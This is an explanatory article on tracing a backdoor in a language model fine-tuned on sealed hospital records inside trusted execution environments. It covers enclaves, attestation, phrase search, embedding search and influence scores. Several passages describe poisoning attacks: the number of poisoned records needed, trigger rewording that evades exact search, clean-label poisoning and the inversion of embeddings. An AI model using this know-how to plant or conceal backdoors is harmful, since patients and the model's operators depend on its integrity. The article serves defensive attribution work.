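# Data attribution inside trusted execution environments

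## What does tracing a fault through sealed training data involve?

Data attribution estimates how much particular training data caused a particular behaviour of a machine-learning model. Engineers usually do this with data they can see. The task is harder when the data belong to several organisations that will not show them to one another, and that agreed to pool them only because a trusted execution environment (TEE) would keep them hidden. A TEE uses hardware to isolate a computation so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory, provided the hardware's protections hold. If a model trained inside the TEE misbehaves, someone has to work out whose records caused the fault without opening everyone's files.

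In a hypothetical case, ten hospitals each supply 100,000 patient records to fine-tune (further train) a general-purpose language model to draft discharge letters. The hospitals seal the records by encrypting them so that only approved code inside a TEE can decrypt them. One hospital's share includes 250 poisoned records. Months later, a doctor notices that the model leaves out drug-interaction warnings whenever a certain odd phrase appears in a patient's notes.

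### Poisoned records, and how few it takes

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a program runs a small batch of records through the model, measures the error (the loss) and computes a gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved. The program then shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss and goes on to the next batch. Each record therefore has a small effect on the weights, mixed with the effects of all the others. The finished weights don't show which records produced them, so an investigator has to reconstruct the link between record and behaviour afterwards.

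Poisoning means inserting harmful examples into training data. It can plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the hospital case, the trigger is the odd phrase. Tests that don't include the trigger will miss the backdoor.

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, then checked whether the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal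 text without it. They measured the rise in perplexity, roughly how improbable the generated text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

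The team's fine-tuning experiments come closer to the hospitals' situation. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples to plant a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German. At all three sizes, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. The hospitals' pool is ten times larger than the largest of these sets. Under the formula Souly and colleagues fitted to the runs, a further tenfold increase would raise the required number by only about 5%, though they warn that such formulas depend heavily on how they are fitted.

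For a simple fault such as a missing warning, 250 records is a reasonable working assumption, but two studies of backdoors in AI agents suggest that complicated faults need more. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that no backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,500 poisoned pretraining documents planted only a weak one. Anthropic's account of its experiment also leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more harmful behaviours.

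If the number of poisoned records stays roughly fixed, each honest contributor who joins makes them harder to find. One record in 4,000 is poisoned in the hospitals' pool, compared with one in 400 in the responsible hospital's share. Even an inspector allowed to open 1,000 random records from the pool would have only about a 22% chance of drawing at least one poisoned record, and might not recognise it.

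### A sealed training run from start to finish

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) attribute three properties to the TEEs they tested. Confidentiality means that the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. Integrity means that the hardware detects tampering with that memory. Attestation means that the hardware produces a statement of which code the machine loaded at launch. The statement contains a measurement, which is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and a signature that a remote party can trace to the chip's manufacturer.

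The hospitals rely on attestation most directly, because they are about to send decryption keys to a computer they do not control. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, describe a system, Citadel++, whose sequence of steps would suit them:

1. Each hospital encrypts its records with its own key and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage. The developer of the model does the same with the model and the training code.
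2. The parties request an attestation from a key service, a program that itself runs in a TEE, and check that it is running the published code.
3. They give the key service their keys and an agreed description of the training run. The service then checks the attestations of the training machines, and passes the keys on only if those machines hold the right code and the agreed settings.
4. The training machines decrypt the records inside protected memory, compute gradients and update the model.
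5. They encrypt the results before writing them to storage, so the trained model leaves the protected region sealed as well.

The hospitals could add a commitment before training begins. In *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues have each contributor compute a hash (a digital fingerprint) of every block of its dataset, then hashes of those hashes, until a single value remains. That value goes into the attestation, and the protected code checks every block it reads against it. The commitment ties a hospital to the exact data it supplied without revealing any records, which gives a later investigator a reliable starting point. However, Guo and colleagues point out that it does not stop a contributor from committing to bad data.

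The keys go only to code that the hospitals have approved. An attribution program has a different measurement from the training program, so the hospitals would have to approve it separately. They would do better to approve it before training, because once a fault appears, the hospital responsible has a reason to refuse.

### Three kinds of protected hardware

Engineers use the word "enclave" for any protected region in which a computation runs. Enclaves are built in quite different ways, and the design determines how much existing software an investigator can reuse and how much code everyone has to trust.

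A process enclave, such as one that Intel SGX creates, isolates a single program from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. The program cannot use the operating system's functions directly, and Guo and colleagues note that writing software for an enclave takes considerable effort. The advantage is that the protected region contains little code.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP provide confidential virtual machines, which isolate a complete virtual computer with its own operating system. Existing training software can run in one with few changes, but the hospitals must then trust the whole operating system. Attestation is also weaker by default, because the hardware measures only what it loads at the start and may miss the operating system and the programs that run later. Confidential containers narrow this gap by including in the attestation a policy that lists the hashes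 of every software package allowed to run. The machine blocks all other packages.

Neither type includes a graphics processor (GPU), and large models can't be trained at a practical speed without one. A confidential GPU closes off part of its memory from the host computer and exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine. On the Nvidia Blackwell hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, traffic between GPUs is encrypted too. A remote party checks one attestation for the virtual machine and another for the GPU before treating the two as a single protected region. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also describes attaching an accelerator that lacks these features to the processor's enclave as an extension of it. Memory size and slowdown vary greatly between these designs, and both limit which attribution methods are practical.

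### Hidden from the investigator as well

The confidentiality that persuades the hospitals to share their records also hides which hospital supplied bad ones. With an ordinary dataset, the developer could search for the odd phrase, read the matching records and look up where they came from. Here neither the developer nor the cloud operator can read any records, and the hospitals cannot read one another's. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a conflict between data confidentiality and model accountability, and presents an early enclave system meant to reconcile them. The conflict also arises without enclaves. *UTrace* (2024), which concerns joint training under secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic way to compute on private inputs, argues that keeping inputs private gives a compromised data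 owner more room to poison the model.

Three methods might let a program inspect the sealed records that people cannot. Trigger matching searches the records for a known trigger. Influence estimation uses gradients to estimate how the model's loss on the faulty output would change if a given record had more or less weight in training. Counterfactual retraining retrains the model without a suspected contributor's data to see whether the fault disappears.

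An investigator must also decide whether to trace the fault to individual records or to larger groups of them. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that most methods score individual records, while some score groups of records or whole datasets. The hospitals need to know both which records to remove and which hospital to question, and a method may be good at one and poor at the other. For instance, adding up a hospital's record scores assumes that the effects of separate records sum, and it hides 250 strong scores among 99,750 irrelevant ones.

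Nobody appears to have published a system that does all of this for a large language model inside trusted hardware. The evidence comes from smaller models in enclaves and from large models on ordinary machines, so any figure for a large model in an enclave is an estimate.

### Who asks, who learns the answer, and who trusts whom

A request for attribution could come from a doctor who uses the model, from its developer or from a regulator. Gu and colleagues let the model's users submit queries and assume that contributors will hand over the records an investigation demands. Guo and colleagues have outside auditors in mind. In the hospital case, suppose that the ten hospitals jointly appoint an investigator, who submits the faulty output and receives the answer. Everyone involved has something to protect:

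| Party | What it wants from the attribution | Whom it has reason to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| An honest hospital | The cause of the fault, with no exposure of its patients and no false accusation | The other hospitals, the developer, the cloud operator and, to a degree, the investigator |
| The hospital that supplied the poison | No finding, or a finding against someone else, if it acted on purpose | Anyone who could check its records |
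| The developer | A repaired model whose weights stay secret | The hospitals and the cloud operator |
| The cloud operator | Payment for hosting, and no blame | Customers who might blame it for the fault |
| The investigator | An answer that stands up when the accused hospital disputes it | Whoever ran the computation, and every hospital |

The hospital in the second row may be an attacker, but it may also have mislabelled its data through carelessness, or an intruder may have inserted records through its systems. In each case, an attribution could correctly identify the hospital without settling the question of blame.

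Chen and colleagues assume that dataset owners can collude with the model's owner, and that the training code may be written to smuggle out private data. Their system therefore confines that code and controls what leaves it. An attribution program deserves at least as much suspicion, because its purpose is to release information about the records.

### Hiding the data, computing correctly, disclosing little

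Before the hospitals allow an attribution, they need assurance that their records will stay hidden while the computation runs, that the computation is the one they agreed to, and that the answer will disclose little about the records behind it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) similarly distinguishes input privacy, which keeps participants in a computation from learning the data, from output privacy, which keeps the recipient of the result from inferring that data. It treats verification as a further problem.

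Trusted hardware is the part of the system that keeps the training data hidden. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) lists secure enclaves among the tools for input privacy, alongside encryption methods that compute on data without decrypting them. The data stay hidden only while the hardware withstands physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, memory access or physical signals). Chen and colleagues leave both out of their analysis.

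Accurate attribution can require so much computation that only a few parties can do it, and *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) addresses how others could check their results. Attestation gives the investigator a partial solution, since it can establish that the agreed program, and no other, produced the scores. It cannot establish whether those scores correctly predict what would happen without the suspect records, because that depends on the attribution method.

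An enclave does not by itself limit disclosure, because it releases whatever its approved code outputs. Suppose the investigator submits a text that describes one particular patient and gets back a very high influence score from one hospital. The investigator may then have good grounds to think that the patient's record is in the pool and that this hospital treated the patient, even though no one has opened a record. Working out whether a known record was in the training data is called membership inference. The trained model can leak in similar ways, so Chen and colleagues add differential privacy to their TEEs. They put random noise into the training updates, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any result. A parameter called epsilon sets the limit.

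The hardware can still help enforce such a limit. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses attestation to assure an auditor that the program generated and applied the noise as specified. The hospitals would have to choose how much noise to add themselves, and enough to hide one patient's record may also obscure the effect of the 250 poisoned ones.

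## Can a discovered trigger be matched to records inside an enclave?

Gu and colleagues designed CalTrain, their early enclave system, to find the training records that most resemble an input that triggers the fault. It works on image classifiers, so the hospitals could not use it unchanged, but a text system would need most of the same parts and face most of the same problems.

### CalTrain's fingerprints

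Contributors encrypt the images they send to CalTrain but leave the class labels readable. After training, a process enclave loads the finished network and runs every training image through it once. For each image, the enclave stores a link with four parts:

- a fingerprint, which is a list of numbers from the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the network converts its results into class probabilities
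- the label, meaning the image's class
- the source, meaning the contributor that supplied the image
- a hash of the image

By the penultimate layer, a network has dropped most of the detail in an image and kept the features that decide its class. Two images that activate similar features therefore get similar fingerprints. CalTrain compares fingerprints by straight-line distance. It subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

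An investigation then runs as follows:

1. A user runs the misclassified image through the model and reads off its predicted class and its fingerprint.
2. The user submits both to a database that holds the stored links.
3. The database measures the distance from the submitted fingerprint to every stored fingerprint in that class and returns the nearest ones.
4. The investigator reads the source of each and asks those contributors for the original images.
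5. The investigator hashes whatever arrives and compares the result with the stored hash. A contributor that hands over a harmless substitute fails the check.

Searching only the predicted class makes sense for a backdoor because the attacker labels the poisoned images with the class that the trigger should produce. The model predicts that same class for the misclassified image.

The last step depends on the suspect's cooperation because CalTrain keeps the links instead of the training data. The investigator can use a hash to detect a false record, but not to recover a missing one. The hospitals could avoid this weakness by leaving their sealed records in storage and approving, before training, a program that opens matching records for the investigator. They should also mix a secret random value into each hash so that someone who can read the hashes can't confirm that a record is in the pool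 by guessing it exactly.

### The face-recognition test

Gu and colleagues tested the search on a face-recognition model with a backdoor. They took the model from the creators of an existing attack, together with the poisoned images behind it. A small stamp on a photograph made the model identify almost anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. The team mixed the poisoned images with the Buckley images from VGG-Face, the dataset used for the original model, and computed a fingerprint of 2,622 numbers for each. They then looked up the nearest neighbours of stamped test photographs. The paper displays three of these queries:

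| Person in the stamped test photograph | Nine nearest training images |
|---|---|
| Ridley Scott | Nine poisoned images |
| Eleanor Tomlinson | Six poisoned images and three mislabelled images of women |
| A.J. Buckley | Nine ordinary images of Buckley |

The Scott query gave the result an investigator would hope for. A two-dimensional plot of the fingerprints was consistent with this, since the stamped training images overlapped with the stamped test images and were separate from the ordinary ones.

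The Buckley query found no poisoned data, although the photograph carried the trigger. Gu and colleagues explain that the model would have identified Buckley correctly anyway, so there was no error to trace. The query still shows that a fingerprint reflects the whole picture, and here the face affected it more than the stamp did. Submitting that photograph would have led an investigator to whoever supplied the genuine Buckley images.

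The Tomlinson query uncovered labelling errors that nobody had planted. When Gu and colleagues checked the 1,000 Buckley entries in VGG-Face by hand, they found that 49.7% showed Buckley, 24.3% were plainly mislabelled and 26.0% had dead links. About a third of the images that still opened were mislabelled. They conclude that these images helped cause the Tomlinson error. That is plausible, but their evidence is the distance between fingerprints, and they don't report retraining the model without those images to see whether the error went away.

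The paper claims that CalTrain can find malicious contributors, but it gives no error rate for identifying them. The team did not divide the images among several contributors, so the test cannot show how often the search would point to an innocent contributor. A nearest-neighbour search also returns the nearest records however far away they are, so without a cut-off it will produce a suspect even when the data contain no poison. The search was also fairly easy because it covered one class with about 1,000 original entries, while the hospitals' million records have no such classes.

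The protected part of the test was also incomplete. Gu and colleagues had a licensing problem with Intel, so they assumed that attestation had already taken place. They wrote the query step with SciPy, an ordinary Python library. They therefore showed that fingerprints can find records with the same conspicuous trigger, but not that a complete protected system can identify the right contributor.

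### Are the fingerprints safe to keep?

CalTrain leaves labels readable, which might be acceptable for photographs of actors. For a model that drafts discharge letters, the letters themselves serve as the labels, so the hospitals would have to seal them too.

Gu and colleagues argue that nobody can turn the fingerprints back into images, because nobody has both the fingerprints and the complete model. The server's operator might obtain the fingerprints, but the model's first layers stay encrypted. The contributors receive the complete model but not the fingerprints. The argument therefore fails if one contributor passes the model to the operator. Gu and colleagues expect contributors not to do this, since it would endanger their own data too. With ten hospitals, however, the operator needs only one careless or dishonest partner, and a hospital that has already poisoned the pooled data is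 hard to trust with the model.

Fingerprints could leak in two further ways. Because SGX offered little protected memory at the time, CalTrain ran only the network's first layers inside the training enclave. The penultimate layer ran outside it, where the operator could watch it process the training images and collect something close to the fingerprints without accessing the database. A contributor might also recover fingerprints through ordinary queries. If the database returns exact distances, the distances from 2,623 suitably chosen points are enough, in principle, to determine a fingerprint of 2,622 numbers.

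Newer attacks weaken the claim that an attacker needs the original model. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs faces from templates, the lists of numbers that face-recognition systems store in place of photographs. Its attack was trained on templates from five networks. On templates from six other networks, between 35% and 47% of the reconstructed faces matched the original photograph, at a setting that wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching pairs. Four earlier attacks, each trained on a single network, reached about 1%, which is what chance would give. The new attack would not work on CalTrain unchanged, since it accepts templates of at most 1,024 numbers, but it shows that keeping a network secret is not enough to protect its outputs.

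The evidence for text is similar. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, much as CalTrain's fingerprint represents a picture. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) trained a program to recover passages from their embeddings. The program guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and corrects the guess, up to five times. Ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, it exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters when the embeddings came from a commercial OpenAI model, and 14.8% when they came from an older open model. The prompts were short questions and instructions, often with stock wording, so a long clinical note would probably be harder to recover word for word.

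This attack requires the ability to query the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares text-reconstruction attacks and finds that all of them need either this access or a set of leaked texts paired with their embeddings. A hospital in the pool could easily have both. It receives the trained model, and if the fingerprint database leaked, it could match 100,000 fingerprints to its own records. It could then use those pairs to train an attack on the other hospitals' records.

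An attacker with neither can still learn something. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for translating embeddings from an unknown model into the embedding space of a known one without paired examples. For each of 8,192 patient records, the method picked the ten most likely of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the two embedding models came from different families, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without the translation. These rates are modest, but the translator had been trained on general questions and encyclopedia text, with no medical records.

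Language models' internal states are the nearest equivalent of CalTrain's fingerprints, and they can reveal more about the input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts produce different internal states, and they present an algorithm that recovers the exact text from those states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem using only the last layer's states, one for each position in the text. If the hospitals stored such states as fingerprints, anyone who also had the model could in principle read the records. The hospitals should therefore protect each fingerprint as strictly as the record it came from, and let only attested code search the database.

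### Searching for an exact phrase

If the doctor has already identified the odd phrase, such as "keeps a spare kite", the investigator may not need fingerprints. A program inside the enclave can search the sealed records for those words.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast way to find a phrase in a body of text. The program splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and then builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "keeps a spare kite" begins are next to one another in this list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. To count them, the program only has to find the first and the last.

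The index takes seven bytes per token: two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list. If the hospitals' records average 500 tokens, the pool contains 500 million tokens. A collection that small needs only four bytes per entry, so the index would take six bytes per token, or 3 GB in total. In the enclave, the search would go like this:

1. Before training, the hospitals approve one program that builds the index and another that searches it.
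2. The first program decrypts the records in protected memory, joins them end to end with separators and builds the suffix array. It also notes where each record starts and which hospital supplied it, and then seals the index.
3. The investigator sends the phrase over an encrypted connection. The second program finds the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 29 steps for each.
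4. The program traces every match back to its record and counts the matching records for each hospital.

Suppose the search finds 254 records, with 250 from Hospital 7 and the other four spread across three hospitals. This is a strong lead, but the phrase might be harmless local slang. The investigator can check by counting how many of the matching records also contain any of the usual drug-interaction warnings. Infini-gram supports such combined searches, and subtracting the result from the first count gives the number of records with no warning. If all 250 of Hospital 7's records lack a warning and three of the other four contain one, the case against Hospital 7's records becomes much stronger. This still doesn't show intent, because one clinic at Hospital 7 may use an unusual template and put its warnings in a separate document.

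On ordinary machines, Liu and colleagues took less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens. Building that index took about two days on one large computer, and at the same rate the hospitals' index would take about a minute. Nobody appears to have timed either step inside an enclave, where encrypted memory and storage would slow them down. Each hospital's share can also have its own index, because the program can add up the counts. If a hospital joins or leaves, the others do not have to rebuild theirs.

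The search is harder when the doctor has a faulty letter but has not spotted the phrase. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's response and finds every stretch of it that appears word for word in the training data. It then keeps the longest and rarest stretches and shows the documents that contain them. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.46 seconds for a response of about 458 tokens. Most of the work is small disk reads, about 960 per response token.

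For the hospitals, searching the model's output would not help, because the fault is a missing warning, which leaves no words to look up. The investigator would have to run the same procedure on the patient's notes, which contain the trigger. Rare stretches of text that recur in the notes behind several faulty letters would be the likely candidates. The enclave could then count how often each one appears in each hospital's records.

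If storage is tight, the hospitals could use the compressed index from *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It is 44% of the size of the original text, but queries are slower. In the paper's collections, counting a phrase of up to ten characters takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. The program can rebuild the original documents from the index, so the index is effectively another copy of the records, as is the suffix array, which keeps the full text alongside it. The hospitals must seal the compressed index just as carefully.

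### Searching for similar records

Exact search fails when the attacker varies the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other documents also contained. A poisoner could do the same by writing "kept two spare kites" in one record and "has a kite in reserve" in another.

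Embedding search can tolerate such changes. The enclave would cut each record into passages, compute an embedding for each passage and store it with the hospital's name. For each query, the enclave would embed the suspicious passage, compare it with all the stored embeddings and count how many of the nearest ones came from each hospital. The embedding model also has to run inside the enclave, since it processes unencrypted records.

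The size of the index depends mainly on how finely the program divides the text. Most of the embedding models that Jha and colleagues tested produce 768 numbers for a passage of up to 512 tokens. The estimates below assume four bytes per number for embeddings, two bytes per number for internal states, and four bytes of text per token:

| Index | Bytes per token | Size for the hospitals' pool |
|---|---|---|
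| Suffix array | 6 | 3 GB |
| Compressed text index | About 1.8 | 0.9 GB |
| One embedding per record | About 6 | 3.1 GB |
| One embedding per 64-token passage | 48 | 24 GB |
| One internal state of 4,096 numbers per token | 8,192 | 4.1 TB |

Using a single embedding per record takes little compute, but it would probably miss the trigger. A phrase of a few tokens makes up about 1% of a 500-token record, and the embedding will mostly reflect the patient's illness and treatment. The nearest neighbours of a heart patient's notes will be the notes of other heart patients. If one hospital specialises in cardiology, it will supply most of the matches whether or not it supplied the poisoned records. The Buckley query failed in the same way, because the face influenced the matches more than the stamp did.

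Shorter passages reduce this problem but make the index larger. The investigator could also use the internal states of the fine-tuned model, as CalTrain does. Unlike a general embedding model, a model with a backdoor has learned to react to the trigger, so its states may group triggered records together even when their wording differs. The face test supports this idea for images but cannot show that the idea holds for a language model and a fault as subtle as a missing warning.

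### Faults that leave nothing to match

Some triggers have no fixed wording. A backdoor might respond to a combination of ordinary facts, such as a patient over 80 who takes a particular drug and goes home on a Friday. Each fact would appear in thousands of clean records, and no single phrase would identify the poisoned ones. An investigator who worked out the combination could search for it, but matching would not help to discover it.

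In clean-label poisoning, the attacker uses only correctly labelled records and relies on the pattern across them to mislead the model. Hospital 7 might submit 250 records that contain "keeps a spare kite", all for patients whose drugs do not interact, so every letter would rightly omit the warning. The model might then learn to leave out warnings whenever the phrase appears, including for patients who need them. A phrase search would still find the 250 records, but the check for missing warnings would not flag them, because no warning was due. If the investigator opened the records, each would look correct and match its hash.

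Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, leaves even less in the records to match. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told one model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes picked up the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models. A hospital that used a language model to write some of its training letters could conceivably pass on that model's habits this way without knowing it, and a search for text about the unwanted habit would find nothing.

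Even a good match cannot prove that a record caused the fault. Liu and colleagues warn users of OLMoTrace not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the model's output. GPT-4o judged only 63% of the first documents listed for each response to be relevant to the topic, and relevance is a much lower standard than causation.

A record can also resemble the faulty case but make the fault less likely. Suppose Hospital 3 had supplied 300 records that contain "keeps a spare kite", each with the warning its patient needed. Hospital 3 would rank above Hospital 7 in a count of the phrase, although its records taught the model to keep the warnings. The check for missing warnings would clear Hospital 3, but only because the investigator knows what the fault looks like in a training record. Without that knowledge, the investigator needs a method that estimates whether a record made the fault more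 or less likely.

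## Can influence scores be computed on records nobody may read?

Influence estimation compares the changes that two texts would make to a model's weights, regardless of their wording. It can therefore give Hospital 3's records a negative score, because the proper warnings in them change the weights in a way that makes the fault less likely. A program inside the enclave can calculate these scores without showing anyone the records. Accuracy is the harder problem, because nobody can calculate the scores exactly for a large model and the usual approximations lose information.

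### The influence formula

The usual formula comes from a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. Yang, Gao and Zheng (2025), in *Sell Data to AI Algorithms Without Revealing It*, set out the derivation, which takes four steps:

1. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over all records as low as possible. At that lowest point the gradient of the average loss is zero, because any remaining slope would let the loss fall further.
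2. Now give one record a small extra weight, ε. Its gradient, g(record), upsets the balance, and the lowest point moves.
3. Close to the old lowest point, the gradient of the average loss grows in proportion to the distance moved. A matrix called the Hessian, H, holds these proportions and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Balance returns when H times the shift cancels ε times g(record), so the shift is −ε H⁻¹ g(record).
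4. A small shift in the weights changes the loss on the query by the dot product of the query's gradient and the shift. (A dot product multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.) The query's loss therefore changes by −ε g(query) · H⁻¹ g(record).

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, leave out the minus sign and the ε, which gives

influence score = g(query) · H⁻¹ g(record)

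With this convention, a positive score means that giving the record more weight would lower the loss on the query. If the query is the faulty letter, a positive score means that the record made the letter more likely. Removing one of N records is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/N, so the formula predicts that removing it will raise the query's loss by the score divided by N.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the average loss curves ten times as sharply along the first as along the second. H then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and H⁻¹ has 0.1 and 1. The faulty letter's gradient is (2, 1).

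| Record | Gradient | Plain dot product with the query | Influence score | Change in the query's loss for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | −0.006 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | −0.02 |
| C | (1, −2) | 0 | −1.8 | +0.018 |

Record A has the largest plain dot product, but it has little effect because it pushes on a weight that the rest of the data tightly constrain. Record B has the largest effect because it pushes on the less constrained weight. Record C makes the faulty letter less likely, as Hospital 3's records with proper warnings would.

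The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around that point. Large language models generally meet neither condition. The formula also describes small changes, and removing all 250 poisoned records might not be a small change. If the backdoor depends on the records jointly, removing them could eliminate the fault altogether, and the sum of 250 separate estimates may not predict that.

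The investigator also has to choose the query well. A faulty letter is mostly ordinary medical prose, so many records unrelated to the error would score highly because they helped the model learn to write letters. The program could score every record against the faulty letter and against the same letter with the warning restored, then subtract the second score from the first. Records that affect both versions equally would score zero. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method with this design, by He and colleagues (2024), which scores a record by its similarity to harmful answers minus its similarity to refusals of the same requests.

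### Why nobody stores the full gradients

A gradient has one number for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, each record's gradient would fill 14 GB at two bytes per number, and the gradients for the hospitals' million records would fill 14 petabytes. The Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries (7 billion squared).

Some of this space can be saved without approximating the gradients. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. For each token, a linear layer's gradient is the product of two lists: the layer's inputs, and the rates at which the loss would change with each of its outputs. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that can store these lists and multiply them only when needed. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the lists for a 500-token record contain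 4.1 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full gradient, but storing the lists for a million records would still take far too much space.

Another option is to store no training gradients. EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature with much smaller matrices, stores those, and recomputes every training gradient for each new batch of queries. It scores well for accuracy, but in an enclave it would have to decrypt all the records and run them through the model again for every investigation.

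### Shrinking a gradient until it fits

LoGRA (Choe et al., 2024) shrinks the two lists before multiplying them, using one fixed random matrix for the layer's inputs and another for the output rates. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it might reduce each list to 32 numbers. It then multiplies the short lists together for each token and adds up the results, which leaves a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It never builds the full gradient in memory. These random projections preserve dot products on average, so two records that pushed the weights in similar directions will still tend to have similar grids.

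LoGRA then estimates the curvature from the shrunken gradients. For each layer, it multiplies the table of all these training gradients by its transpose and adds a small constant, called damping, to the diagonal so the matrix has a stable inverse. The number of entries in this matrix is the square of the grid's size, so a grid of 1,024 numbers gives a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. A larger grid gives more accurate scores but needs more memory, so the available memory limits accuracy.

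LoRIF, the method that Li and colleagues propose, adds two further approximations:

- It replaces each grid with a column and a row whose product comes as close as possible to the grid. A 32 × 32 grid then takes 64 numbers. LoRIF can keep several such pairs per grid for greater accuracy.
- It finds the directions in which the training gradients vary most and corrects for curvature only in those. A standard piece of algebra, the Woodbury identity, gives the inverse without forming the large matrix.

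LoRIF divides the dot product of the query's and the record's gradients by the damping λ. For each direction it has kept, it then subtracts the product of the query's component, the record's component and σ²/(λ(λ + σ²)), where σ² measures how much the training gradients vary in that direction.

In the two-weight example, H equals a damping of 1 on both weights plus 9 on the first, so LoRIF needs to keep only the first direction. The correction factor is 9/(1 × 10), or 0.9. Record A's score is 6 − 0.9 × (2 × 3) = 0.6, and record C's is 0 − 0.9 × (2 × 1) = −1.8. Both match the earlier scores.

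With one column and one row per grid, LoRIF kept only 30% to 39% of the squared size of real gradients in a small model and a 7-billion-parameter model, and 55% to 74% in a 70-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues found that this loss was usually worth accepting, because the saved space allowed a larger grid, which improved the scores more than extra columns and rows did.

### What has to happen inside the enclave

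Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on an ordinary server. In the hospitals' system, the work would divide as follows:

| Step | What the program handles unencrypted | What it writes outside protected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the random matrices | No patient data | The matrices, which need not be secret |
| Run each record through the finished model and compute its gradient | The record and the model's weights | Nothing |
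| Project and factor the gradient | Numbers computed directly from the record | Sealed columns and rows, with a record number and hospital |
| Estimate the curvature | The columns and rows of all records | Sealed directions and their sizes |
| Compute the query's gradient | The faulty letter, the patient's notes and the weights | Nothing |
| Score the records | The query's gradient and the gradient index | Whatever result the hospitals approved |

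The program needs the records only while it computes their gradients, because a training record enters the formula only through its gradient. The sealed columns and rows then form a gradient index. The gradients don't depend on the query, so a later investigation can combine a new query with the old index and leave the records encrypted. If the hospitals had agreed on a separate key for the index, scoring could continue even after a guilty hospital withdrew the key to its records. The investigator would still need the high-scoring records to check what they contain.

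The index is valid for only one version of the model. If the developer fine-tunes the model again, its weights change and the enclave has to recompute the gradients. The hospitals should also fix the random matrices before training, so that no one can try several sets and choose the one that gives a convenient answer.

The stored gradients still carry information about patients, so the index needs the same protection as fingerprints do.

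### How well do the scores predict retraining?

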